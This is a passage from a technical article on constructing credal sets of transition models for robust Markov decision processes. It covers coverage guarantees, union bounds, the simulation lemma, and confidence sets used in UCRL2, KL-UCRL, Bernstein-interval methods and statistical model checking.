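# Constructing credal sets of environment dynamics from data

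## Transition models, credal sets and what coverage means

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, used in place of a single distribution when the evidence leaves several possible. In sequential decision problems, the distributions describe the environment by giving the probability of each next state, given the agent's current state and action. An agent with a limited record of past transitions can keep every description of the environment that fits the record, then work out how a plan would fare under the worst and the best of them. Operations researchers and computer scientists usually call these sets ambiguity sets or uncertainty sets. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces work on them back to 1973, though the field has been busy only since the mid-2000s.

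Proposals to verify AI systems against a formal model of the world need credal sets because a proof about a single estimated model applies to the real environment only if the estimate is exactly right. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, keeps imprecise probabilistic models as a goal. However, Ammann considers early international agreement on deploying AI through this kind of verification less likely than it once seemed.

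### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition model P, which gives a probability distribution P(· | s, a) over next states for each state-action pair. The Markov assumption is that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the simplest kind takes the same action π(s) every time the agent is in state s. The rewards lie between 0 and R, and the agent knows every part of the process except P.

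A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total:

V(π, P, s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

No policy can be worth more than R/(1 − γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.99 that ceiling is 100, so values run from 0 to 100. The value also satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits it into the reward now and the value of wherever the agent lands:

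V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

This is easy to solve when P is known. We start with any guess at V, substitute it into the right-hand side to get the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

### Robust value and rectangular sets

When a set C of transition models replaces the single model P, the robust value of a policy π is the smallest V(π, P, s) over all P in C, and the upper value is the largest. The robust value is what the policy would get if an opponent saw it and then picked the transition model in C that gives it the lowest value.

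How hard the opponent's problem is depends on the shape of C. In a rectangular set, each state-action pair has its own set C(s, a) of next-state distributions, and the opponent may pick from each one independently of the others. The robust value of a policy then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ min Σ p(s′) V(s′), with the minimum over p in C(s, π(s)).

To find the best policy as well, one maximises the right-hand side over actions. Grand-Clément explains that this works because the right-hand side at state s depends only on the opponent's choice at s, and rectangularity lets the opponent minimise separately at every state and still end up with a transition model in C. In effect, the opponent is solving an ordinary Markov decision process whose "actions" are the members of C(s, a), and repeated substitution converges at the same rate as before. Each round requires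 minimising a linear function over C(s, a), which is a small linear program if linear inequalities describe that set.

Without rectangularity, even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no one knows an efficient general method and few expect to find one. Grand-Clément proves this using the problem of deciding whether a round trip can visit every town on a map exactly once. The states are towns, some of them connected by roads, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in its home town. The opponent chooses transition probabilities to keep the agent away from home, but the probabilities of arriving in each town must also add up to 1. This constraint caps the average time between visits home at the number of towns. The opponent can make every return take that long only if some round trip visits each town exactly once, so finding the worst case would show whether such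 a trip exists.

Another of Grand-Clément's examples can be used to measure how much rectangularity lowers the value an agent can guarantee. From a start state, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1, and the other leads to a bad state with reward 0. The agent then returns to the start. It does not know which action is the good one. If it tosses a coin to choose its first action and from then on repeats whichever action works, its expected discounted return with γ = 0.99 is 49.3 under either of the two possible models. If the set is made convex by adding all the mixtures of the two models, the best guaranteed value falls to 24.9, because in one of those mixtures both actions reach the good state half the time and there is nothing to learn. If the set is also made rectangular, the value falls to 0, because the opponent can then send both actions to the bad state, a combination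 the agent had ruled out from the start.

Once a set is rectangular, taking its convex hull doesn't loosen the lower bound any further, because a linear function over the hull is smallest at one of the original points. If a rectangular set encloses one whose transition distributions are more tightly linked, it still gives a valid lower bound, though a looser one. Most constructions use rectangular sets for this reason.

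### A data set of ten transitions

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, use an example small enough to work by hand. One state-action pair has three possible next states, with true probabilities (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). The agent does not know these probabilities, but it has seen ten transitions, with 3 to the first state, 2 to the second and 5 to the third. A larger dataset in the same proportions, (300, 200, 500), shows the effect of having a hundred times as much data. The quantity to bound is the probability of reaching the third state, which equals the expected value of the next state when the three states have values 0, 0 and 1. The bound may fail with probability at most δ = 0.1.

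In both records the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities, which simplifies the arithmetic. It also means that any set centred on the frequencies will contain the truth, so we can use the example to compare the widths of different sets, but not to measure how often a method fails. Ten draws from this distribution produce exactly (3, 2, 5) only about 8.5% of the time.

### Why containing the true model is enough

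Write P* for the true transition model and suppose it belongs to C. Then for every policy π and every starting state s,

min V(π, P, s) ≤ V(π, P*, s) ≤ max V(π, P, s), with the minimum and maximum over P in C.

P* is one of the models over which the minimum and maximum are taken, so its value must lie between them. This holds for any policy π and any rewards.

If the data are random, so is the set C, because the agent computes it from them. Suppose C contains P* with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever C contains P*, the inequalities hold for all policies simultaneously, so they hold for the policy the agent adopts, even if it chose that policy by maximizing the robust value computed from the same data. The true value of that policy therefore lies between the two bounds with probability at least 1 − δ.

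The guarantee should hold for all policies together because an agent uses the bounds to choose among them. If an agent computes a separate 95% lower bound for each of 100 candidate policies and adopts the policy with the highest bound, up to five of the bounds may, on average, be too high, and choosing the highest favours those. A set C with 95% coverage avoids this problem because all the bounds computed from it hold whenever C contains P*.

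Grand-Clément leaves this result as an exercise. Petrik and Russell prove its lower bound for a common way of constructing the set from observed frequencies, again for all policies simultaneously. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, use the result to certify policies for systems with learned probabilities. Their set contains the true system with probability at least 1 − δ, so the lower bound on performance also holds with at least that probability.

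Containment is sufficient, but the bound can survive without it. Petrik and Russell isolate the weaker condition that does the work. Let v be the robust value function of a policy π. Then v is a valid lower bound on the true value if, at every state s,

min Σ p(s′) v(s′) ≤ Σ P*(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′), with the minimum over p in C(s, π(s)).

This holds because, by the condition, applying the true Bellman operator to v gives a result that is at least v everywhere. Raising the operator's input never lowers its output, so applying it repeatedly never gives a result below v. These results converge to the true value, which is therefore at least v.

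The condition is a single inequality per state, whereas requiring C(s, a) to contain the true distribution constrains the whole distribution. In the three-state example, suppose the set contains only the distribution (0.6, 0, 0.4). Every entry is wrong, but the set still gives a valid lower bound of 0.4 on the third state's true probability of 0.5. If the agent instead cares about the first state, so that the next states are worth 1, 0 and 0, the same set gives an invalid lower bound of 0.6 on a probability of 0.3. Some Bayesian constructions deliberately use this freedom by fitting the set to the values that matter. Containment is a stricter requirement, but it makes the lower bound valid for every policy and reward function.

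### Two readings of "95%"

The coverage of a set is the probability that it contains its target, which here is the true transition model. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, the word can also mean how well the data support the policy of interest, which depends on how often the relevant states appear in the data. Steier (2025) uses it this way in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. Poor coverage in the second sense need not reduce coverage in the first, because a sound set widens when data are scarce. For example, if some state-action pair never appears in the data, Schnitzer and colleagues let each of its transition probabilities lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so the set is certain to contain the true probabilities for that pair.

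Even in the first sense, "95% coverage" has two readings, which differ in what is random.

In one reading, the true model is fixed and the data vary. If we repeatedly collected new data and built a set from each sample, at least 95% of those sets would contain the true model, whatever it is. A set with this property is called a confidence region. For example, suppose we observe ten transitions and estimate the chance of reaching the third state as its observed frequency plus or minus 0.3. If the true chance is 0.5, this rule fails only when the third state occurs 0, 1, 9 or 10 times. Those cases make up 22 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of hits and misses, so the rule succeeds 97.9% of the time. It can fail more often for other true values, but never more than 7% of the time, so it is valid at the 90% level. For the counts (3, 2, 5), it gives the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. The 90% is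 a property of the rule, not of this particular interval, which either contains the true value or does not.

The other reading holds the data fixed and lets the model vary. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible transition models, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. A 95% credible region is a set of models with 95% posterior probability. For example, if the prior treats every distribution over the three states as equally likely and the observed counts are (3, 2, 5), the posterior probability that the chance of the third state lies between 0.2 and 0.8 is 97.7%.

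The two percentages nearly agree under this prior, but they measure different things. Suppose the agent's prior is instead equivalent to having already seen the first two states 19 times each and the third state never. After the same ten observations, the same interval has a posterior probability of 4.8%. The 97.9% stays the same because its calculation doesn't use a prior.

Petrik and Russell distinguish the two cases by what each probability is conditional on: the data set in the Bayesian case and the true model in the other. The containment argument works for both, and the resulting bound on value holds with the same kind of probability as the region. A bound from a confidence region holds in at least 95% of repeated data sets, whereas a bound from a credible region holds with 95% posterior probability, which is only as trustworthy as the prior. Both interpretations assume that one fixed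 transition model generates the data, which is not true of some environments.

### Sharing out the error budget

To cover a whole environment, the set for every state-action pair must contain its target. Suppose there are 20 states and 5 actions, hence 100 pairs, and each set contains its target with probability 0.9. If the failures are independent, the probability that all 100 sets contain their targets is 0.9 to the power 100, or about 0.003%.

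The usual remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the failures depend on one another. To keep the total failure probability within δ = 0.1, an agent can therefore allow each of the 100 pairs a failure probability of 0.001. All the sets together will then hold with probability at least 0.9. Schnitzer and colleagues begin with an interval for each transition from a pair to a next state. In the same environment that makes 2,000 intervals, each allowed a failure probability of 0.00005.

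Dividing the allowed failure probability among many state-action pairs typically enlarges each set only modestly, because its size grows with the square root of the logarithm of 1/δ. The three-state example has only one pair, so that pair can use the whole 0.1.

### From width to value

Coverage alone is easy to achieve. The set of all distributions over three states has coverage 1, but it only bounds the chance of reaching the third state between 0 and 1. A set that holds only the observed frequencies has zero width, but with ten samples it contains the true distribution only 8.5% of the time. With 1,000 samples this falls to about 0.09%, although the frequencies are usually much closer to the truth. A useful set needs both stated coverage and small width, and how small the width must be depends on its effect on value.

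A standard calculation, the simulation lemma, turns width into value error. Let P be the true model and Q an estimate. For every state-action pair, suppose the L1 distance between their next-state distributions, the sum over next states of |P(s′ | s, a) − Q(s′ | s, a)|, is at most ψ. Fix a policy π, and let D be the largest gap over all states between its value under P and its value under Q. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other cancels the rewards and leaves

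V(π, P, s) − V(π, Q, s) = γ Σ P(s′) [V(π, P, s′) − V(π, Q, s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′) − Q(s′)] V(π, Q, s′),

where P(s′) and Q(s′) are short for the probabilities of s′ after taking π(s) in s. The first term on the right is an average of gaps, so its size is at most γD.

For the second, note that the differences P(s′) − Q(s′) add up to zero. Subtracting a constant from every value therefore changes nothing. The values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ), and after subtracting the midpoint none is further than R/(2(1 − γ)) from zero. The second term is then at most γψR/(2(1 − γ)). Putting the two together gives D ≤ γD + γψR/(2(1 − γ)), and solving for D,

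D ≤ γψR / (2(1 − γ)²).

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from how large values can be and the other from how long errors go on accumulating.

For one state-action pair with three next states, the frequency-based set that Petrik and Russell describe has an L1 radius of ψ = √((2/n) ln(8/δ)) after n samples. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, ψ is 0.0936. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the resulting bound on value error is 463, which is uninformative because values range only from 0 to 100.

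Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 requires ψ to be about 0.002. Since ψ falls only as 1/√n, that takes roughly 2.1 million samples of the pair. If there are 100 such pairs and the agent divides its allowed failure probability among them, each pair needs 4.4 million samples. These numbers are large mainly because of the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, where values run only from 0 to 10, an error of a tenth of the range needs about 18,000 samples of a single pair.

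Is the mathematics simply being wasteful? Partly. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion adds a fresh error of up to ψ/2 in probability at every step. At ψ = 0.0936 those errors sum to more than 1 after 22 steps, which is more probability than there is to misplace. They track instead how much the two models' predictions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ψ/2) to the power t, which shrinks towards zero but never passes it. For rewards between 0 and 1 this gives the bound

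D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ψ/2)).

With the same γ and ψ, the error bound is 82, which is within the range of 100 but is a weak guarantee. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 would still take about 1.7 million samples.

This formula cannot be improved using ψ alone, because Lobel and Parr give an example that attains it. In the first model, a state gives a reward of 1 per step and always leads back to itself, so its value is 100. In the second, the process leaves that state with probability ψ/2 per step and enters a state that gives no reward and has no exit. A 4.7% chance of leaving per step is hard to notice in a short record, but it cuts the value from 100 to about 18. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes the result as a sign that further progress has to come from changing what a learned model is trained to get right.

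Lobel and Parr also show that if an agent adopts the policy that is best under the estimate Q, it can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the value error.

These are all worst-case figures, because they assume that an error in the transition probabilities can move the agent between the best possible state and the worst. In many environments, the values of states differ by much less. If the values of any two states differ by at most 1 under the estimated model, the second term in the derivation above is at most γψ/2, and the value error is at most γψ/(2(1 − γ)). For the same 1,000 samples, this bound is 4.6, compared with 463 from the general formula. If the agent's set is rectangular, it can compute the range of values directly by solving the robust Bellman equation for its own rewards and policy. This range is often far narrower than the formula's bound.

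## UCRL2: a ball around the observed frequencies

The most direct way to build a rectangular set is to take the frequencies observed for each state-action pair and include every distribution within some distance of them. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the standard algorithm of this kind, UCRL2 (UCRL stands for "upper confidence reinforcement learning"). It is for an agent that learns while it acts and tries to get a high undiscounted average reward per step. The algorithm uses the set to choose what to try next rather than to guarantee a minimum reward, but the proof that the set contains the true model does not depend on that use.

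### One episode

The agent works in episodes and makes a new plan at the start of each. Suppose an episode starts at time step t. For each state-action pair the agent counts its earlier visits, N(s, a), and computes the observed next-state frequencies p̂. With S states and A actions, its set for the pair contains every distribution p with

‖p − p̂‖₁ ≤ √( 14 S log(2At/δ) / max(1, N(s, a)) ),

where the left side is the L1 distance and log is the natural logarithm. UCRL2 does not assume known rewards, so it puts a similar interval around each observed mean reward. For a pair with no visits the radius is more than 2. No two distributions are further apart than 2, so the ball then contains all of them.

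Next the agent looks for the policy and the model in the set that together give the highest average reward. Jaksch and colleagues do this with extended value iteration, which treats the choice of p as part of the action. It starts from u(s) = 0 for every state and repeats

u(s) ← max over a of [ highest plausible reward for (s, a) + max Σ p(s′) u(s′) ], with the inner maximum over p in the ball.

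The agent can compute the inner maximum without a linear programming solver. It sorts the next states by u, adds half the radius to the probability of the best one (stopping at 1), and removes the same amount from the others, starting with the worst. For example, the radius is 0.645 for the record of 1,000 transitions with frequencies (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). If the three states have values 0, 0.5 and 1, the third state's probability rises by 0.322 to 0.822. The first state loses all of its 0.3 and the second loses the remaining 0.022, which leaves (0, 0.178, 0.822). The expected value rises from 0.6 to 0.911. Once the states are sorted, each state-action pair takes a number of operations proportional to S, so a full round takes about S²A operations.

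The rounds stop when the increases in the states' values differ by less than 1/√t. The resulting policy is within 1/√t of the best average reward that any model in the set allows.

The agent follows this policy until it has visited some state-action pair as many times during the episode as in all earlier episodes, and then it plans again. Because each episode doubles some pair's count (or makes a first visit), there are at most SA log₂(8T/SA) episodes in T steps. With 20 states, 5 actions and a million steps, the agent plans at most about 1,630 times.

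### Where the radius comes from

The L1 distance between p̂ and the true distribution p is twice the largest amount by which p̂ overstates the probability of any subset of next states. For one fixed subset, the share of n transitions that land in it is an average of n independent zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray, limits the chance of an overstatement of ε/2 or more to exp(−nε²/2). With m possible next states there are 2ᵐ − 2 subsets to check, leaving out the empty set and the full set, where no error is possible. The union bound then gives

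P( ‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2ᵐ − 2) exp(−nε²/2).

This is the form of Weissman's inequality that Jaksch and colleagues use. The original has a better exponent when no subset of next states has a probability close to one half, as Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018) restate it in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*. The agent would have to know something about p to use this, and it would gain nothing in the three-state example because the third state alone has probability 0.5. Mardia and colleagues also tighten the inequality itself when the number of possible next states is large.

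Setting the right-hand side equal to an allowed failure probability η, rounding 2ᵐ − 2 up to 2ᵐ, and solving for ε gives the radius ε = √((2/n)(m log 2 + log(1/η))). The m log 2 term comes from the number of subsets of the m states, so the radius grows roughly with the square root of the number of states.

That growth is necessary if the set has to work for every possible value function, because the total L1 error does grow this way when the next states are about equally likely. For a single value function fixed before the data arrive, one application of Hoeffding's inequality is enough, and its bound does not depend on m. With 100 next states and η = 0.1, the ball allows an error in expected value 5.6 times as large as that single application does. The agent cannot simply use the smaller figure, because the value functions it plans with depend on the data.

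### Why the visit counts need their own union

Weissman's inequality applies to a number of samples fixed in advance, but N(s, a) is not, because the agent decides whether to return to a pair partly based on what happened there. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin until it first comes up tails. If they stop after one toss, the observed frequency of heads is 0, however the coin is weighted. So given that N = 1, the frequency does not have the same distribution as the result of one ordinary toss.

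The remedy is to imagine that each state-action pair has an endless sequence of next states, drawn before the agent starts. The agent's nth visit to the pair reveals the nth state in the sequence. Its choices affect how many of these states it sees, but not what they are. If the bound holds for the first n states for every n that could occur, it holds for however many the agent sees.

In their appendix, Jaksch and colleagues allow each pair and each possible count a failure probability of δ/(20SAt⁷). Putting this into Weissman's inequality gives

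ε = √( (2/n) log(2^S · 20SAt⁷/δ) ),

which they round up to the tidier radius above. At step t a pair has at most t − 1 visits, so the failures for one pair add up to less than δ/(20SAt⁶), and those for all SA pairs to less than δ/(20t⁶). The reward intervals add at most δ/(60t⁶). Altogether, the chance that the true model lies outside the set at step t is less than δ/(15t⁶).

Summed over all t from 1 onwards, this comes to about 0.068δ. With δ = 0.1, the probability that every set the agent could ever build contains the true model is therefore at least 99.3%, far above the nominal 90%. The rest of δ covers other random events in the analysis of rewards. That analysis also needs late failures to be extremely rare, which is why t is raised to the seventh power.

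An agent that knows in advance how long it will run can use a union bound over fewer events. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that learns from people's comparisons of its behaviour, some of which an adversary has flipped. The transition data are clean, and they use a Weissman ball for them. They fix the number of episodes K and the steps per episode H, so their union bound includes each possible number of visits only once. The radius is √(2L/N), capped at 2, where L = S log 2 + log(2HSAK/δ).

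### The optimistic end and the pessimistic end

If the set contains the true model, the best average reward within the set is at least the best that the real environment allows. The agent's estimate may therefore be too high, but it is too low by at most the planning tolerance of 1/√t. Any reward the agent then misses must come from overestimating its own policy. UCRL2 relies on this principle, known as optimism in the face of uncertainty.

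The same event also guarantees a lower bound on the value. *Second-Order Smooth Planning with Optimal-Transport Bellman Smoothing* (2026) computes both bounds, using the maximum over the set of next-state distributions for the upper bound and the minimum for the lower. With an L1 ball, the pessimistic step reverses the optimistic one, moving probability from the highest-value states to the lowest-value state. In the example with values 0, 0.5 and 1, the agent moves 0.322 of the probability from the third state to the first and gets (0.622, 0.2, 0.178), with an expected value of 0.278.

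The coverage proof doesn't require the agent to be optimistic, either. A cautious agent could build the same balls and adopt the policy with the highest robust value. But it may then avoid the state-action pairs it knows least about. The balls for those pairs would slowly grow instead of shrinking, because t appears in the logarithm, and the agent might never discover that a better policy was safe.

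### Regret

Regret is the reward an agent misses by having to learn: T times the best achievable average reward, minus what the agent collected in T steps. The bound for UCRL2 depends on the diameter D of the environment. For each ordered pair of states, take the expected travel time from one to the other under the policy that makes the trip fastest; D is the longest of these times. Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

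34 D S √( A T log(T/δ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, for all T > 1 at once.

The main term follows from the width of the balls. On each step, the overestimate due to transitions is at most half the range of u times the distance between the optimistic distribution and the true one. Both lie in the ball, so they are at most two radii apart. The range of u is at most D, because an agent in a poor state can reach a good one in D steps on average and loses at most one unit of reward per step on the way. The overestimate per step is therefore at most D times the radius. The radius shrinks as 1/√N, and the sum of 1/√N over all visits is at most about 2.4√(SAT). Multiplying this sum by D and by the √S in the radius gives D S √(AT), apart from the logarithm and constant factors.

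No algorithm can improve much on UCRL2's dependence on T. For any learner, Jaksch and colleagues construct an environment in which the expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT), provided S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 log S/log A, and T is at least DSA. The environment consists of many copies of a small problem with one unrewarding state and one rewarding state. All actions lead from the unrewarding state to the rewarding one with the same small probability, except for a single action in a single copy, which has a slightly higher probability and which the learner has to find.

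The gap between the two bounds is large in practice. With 20 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 30 and δ = 0.1, the upper bound falls below T, the maximum possible regret, only after about 116 billion steps. The lower bound at that point is about 400,000. The upper bound is useful for comparing algorithms as T grows, but not for predicting how long learning will take.

The regret bound also gives little assurance of safety during learning. Regret is summed over all steps, so the average can be small even after a run of terrible steps early on. An optimistic agent seeks out poorly known actions because they might be excellent, even if other models in the same set make them disastrous. The damage is limited because the diameter D is assumed to be finite, which means that from any state some policy can reach any other state in at most D steps on average. If one action can break the agent permanently,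 D is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Unreachable states cause a related failure. UCRL2 assigns the highest possible reward to any state it has never seen, and its balls always include transition probabilities that give a small chance of reaching that state. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can keep pursuing such a state and never settle on a good policy. For environments that change a known number of times, they restart the algorithm on a schedule, which makes the regret bound grow as T to the power 2/3 instead of 1/2.

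### The ten transitions again

The shared example uses three states, one action and δ = 0.1. After ten transitions, the UCRL2 radius is about 4.8, so the ball contains every distribution and the lower bound on the probability of reaching the third state is 0. After 1,000 transitions, the radius is 0.645, which gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.322 = 0.178. If the observed frequencies stay the same, the bound first rises above zero after 375 transitions.

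The frequency-based set used earlier to bound value error is a Weissman ball for a single state-action pair and a number of samples fixed in advance. Its radius is 0.94 after ten transitions and 0.094 after 1,000, and its lower bounds are 0.03 and 0.45 respectively. UCRL2 would need about 68,000 transitions to reach a radius of 0.094.

Much of the difference comes from rounding up the formula to simplify it. Without the final rounding, UCRL2's radius after 1,000 transitions would be 0.337 instead of 0.645, with the same proof of coverage. The rounded formula multiplies the log t term by S, although only the term for the number of subsets needs that factor. Ni and Lai's formula, with one step per episode and 1,000 episodes, gives 0.162. The unrounded expression or a tighter union bound is better for someone who wants a bound on value rather than a neat theorem.

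### Kullback-Leibler balls

The shape of the ball matters too. In the optimistic calculation above, the L1 ball allowed a probability of zero for a state that the agent had reached 300 times. Filippi, Cappé and Garivier (2011) object to this in *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. They also object that the calculation keeps assigning probability to a valuable state that the agent has never reached from the pair, however much data it has collected. They note that a slight change in the values can make the optimistic distribution jump from one corner of the ball to another.

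Their algorithm, KL-UCRL, replaces the L1 distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(p̂, q) = Σ p̂(s′) log( p̂(s′)/q(s′) ),

and keeps every q for which this is at most C/N. The constant C depends on the numbers of states and actions, the run length and δ. It is about 31 for the shared example with 1,000 steps. If q gives probability zero to any state the agent has seen, the divergence is infinite, so q is outside the set. If a state has never appeared in n transitions, its probability can be at most 1 − exp(−C/n), which is roughly C/n. The corresponding limit for an L1 ball is half the radius, which falls only as 1/√n. After 1,000 transitions the two limits are 0.031 for KL-UCRL and 0.32 for UCRL2; after 100,000 they are about 0.0003 and 0.04.

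Finding the best or worst distribution in the set takes a search over one number, which Filippi and colleagues do with Newton's method. Whether that distribution gives an unseen state any probability depends on the state's value and on how strong the evidence is that it can't be reached. In one of their examples, the frequencies are (0.3, 0.7, 0) and the values are 1, 2 and 3. The optimistic distribution gives the third state some probability only while C/n is above 0.045, or for about the first 700 transitions if C is 31. In a robust calculation, an unseen state that is far worse than the others keeps some probability in the worst-case distribution for much longer, because the threshold for C/n is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap in value.

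KL-UCRL has a regret bound of the same order as UCRL2's, but it did better in simulations. Filippi and colleagues ran both algorithms 20 times on RiverSwim, a row of six states in which the agent must swim against a current to find the large reward, and on SixArms, where it must find the best of six hard-to-reach states. KL-UCRL had the lower average regret on both, and on random environments in which each state connects to about half of the others. Learning that most states do not lead directly to the best one matters a great deal in these tests.

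### Bernstein intervals

Hoeffding's inequality treats every subset of next states as if its probability were one half, where random variation is greatest. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, give each next state its own interval around p̂(s′), with half-width

2√( p̂(s′)(1 − p̂(s′)) ℓ/N ) + 6ℓ/N, where ℓ = log(6SAN/δ),

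and call the result UCRL2B. For a state that has never appeared the first term vanishes, so the limit again falls almost as fast as 1/N. The logarithm contains the pair's own count N in place of the time t. The failure probabilities for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on then have a finite sum, and the agent does not need to know how long it will run. Streams of sets with this property are confidence sequences.

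| Set | Lower bound on third state, 10 transitions | Same, 1,000 transitions | Most probability for a state unseen in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weissman ball, one pair, fixed n | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Ni and Lai's ball | 0 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| UCRL2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| KL-UCRL | 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| UCRL2B | 0 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

Every row except the first allows for three pairs and a random number of visits. In the middle of the range, Ni and Lai's L1 ball gives a better bound than either refinement, because Hoeffding's inequality works well when the probability is one half. The refinements are better for rare and unseen states. Real environments have many of these, since most states lead directly to only a few others.

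The regret bound for UCRL2B reflects this. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of next states that any pair can lead to. With 20 states, a diameter of 30 and Γ = 3, this is about 14 times smaller than D S √(AT). Only part of the improvement comes from the set. An earlier analysis of the same kind of intervals gave D√(ΓSAT), and Fruit and colleagues reduced D to √D by showing that the sum of the variances of the next state's value over the run grows as DT rather than D²T.

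In *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019) present UCRL-V, which puts a Bernstein bound on every subset of next states. They show that the planner needs to check only S of the 2^S constraints. UCRL-V ends an episode once the proportional increases in the visit counts add up to 1, so many small increases can end it just as one doubling would. They state a regret of √(DSAT) up to logarithmic factors, which would match the lower bound.

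However, their formula for the intervals divides the error budget by a multiple of S²A log t rather than by the number of subsets, which makes the intervals too narrow when S is large. Suppose a pair leads to 1,000 next states with equal probability and the agent has a million samples of it. The frequencies will typically understate the probability of some subset by about 0.0126, but the formula allows at most about 0.0033. The true distribution then almost certainly lies outside the set. The regret proof assumes that the set contains the true model, so in such environments it needs wider intervals or a different argument.

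A different argument works for agents that do not need to plan over the set. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that draws a model at random from its posterior and follows the best policy for it. The confidence set appears only in the proof. A model stays in the set only if the average next-state value it predicts, under its own optimal value function, roughly matches the average in the data. For any one model, including the true one, that value function is fixed before the data arrive, so it is enough to bound a single average, without a union over subsets. But the value function depends on all of the model's transitions at once, so the set is not rectangular and the robust Bellman equation does not apply to it.

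### What recent papers use

L1 balls, divergence balls and Bernstein intervals all remain in use. Ni and Lai use Weissman's ball and trace a factor of S in their regret bound to its S log 2 term. In every setting they simulated, the reward and transition sets contained the truth throughout all ten trials, but ten trials are too few to distinguish 90% coverage from 99%. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also presents UCRL with an L1 ball. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-Time Episodic MDPs with Poisson Decision Epochs* (2026) extends the method to decisions that come at random times, and its sets also shrink around the observed frequencies. The planning paper that computes both ends of the value range leaves the choice of set open and lists Kullback-Leibler, Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds as options.

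Researchers who want sharper rates often use Bernstein intervals. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines them with the doubling rule for episodes in a setting where losses are occasionally extreme. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) uses them to learn how to allocate goods and charge bidders over time.

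*Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (2026) also uses Bernstein intervals, one for each next state, with a union bound over next states, pairs and visit counts. It then intersects the sets from all visit counts that are powers of two. With the stated probability, all the sets simultaneously contain the true distribution, so their intersection does too, and an agent that uses the intersection never has to give up a bound it has already established.

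## Interval models that are re-estimated as data arrive

UCRL2 uses data to earn reward, while statistical model checking uses the same kind of data to estimate the highest probability with which any policy can reach a goal state in an unknown Markov decision process. The "goal" may be a bad event, such as messages colliding on a network, in which case this probability measures how unreliable the system can get. A program simulates the process until it can report an interval of width at most ε for the probability, with at most a δ chance of being wrong. There is no discounting or deadline, so reaching the goal after a million steps counts as much as reaching it at once.

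### Sampling, inferring and solving

Most of these programs repeat three steps. First, they sample paths through the process and count how often each state-action pair led to each next state. Second, they use the counts to infer an interval for every transition probability. Third, they solve the resulting interval model by finding the lowest and highest values that the intervals allow. If the two values are more than ε apart, they begin another round.

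An interval model is a rectangular set, so the robust Bellman equation applies, with goal states fixed at a value of 1 and no other rewards. The opponent gives each next state the lowest probability its interval allows, then assigns the remaining probability to the least valuable states first, up to their upper limits. The lower values start at 0 and rise. The upper values start at 1 and fall, but if two states can lead back to each other forever, each can stay at 1 only because the other does. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) looks for such closed groups of states and lowers their upper values to that of the best way out, or to 0 if there is none. It gave the first practical algorithm of this kind for unlimited time. On a benchmark with 272 states, the algorithm's predecessor would have needed about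 10³³⁸ simulated steps before its first update.

### Two intervals for one probability

Suppose a pair has n recorded transitions, of which k led to a particular state. Hoeffding's inequality, which also underlies the L1 ball, gives the interval

k/n ± √( ln(2/δ′) / (2n) ),

where δ′ is the failure probability allowed for this one interval, and anything below 0 or above 1 is cut off. The Clopper-Pearson interval works with the binomial distribution itself. Its lower end is the value of p at which k or more hits in n tries would have probability δ′/2, and its upper end is the value at which k or fewer would.

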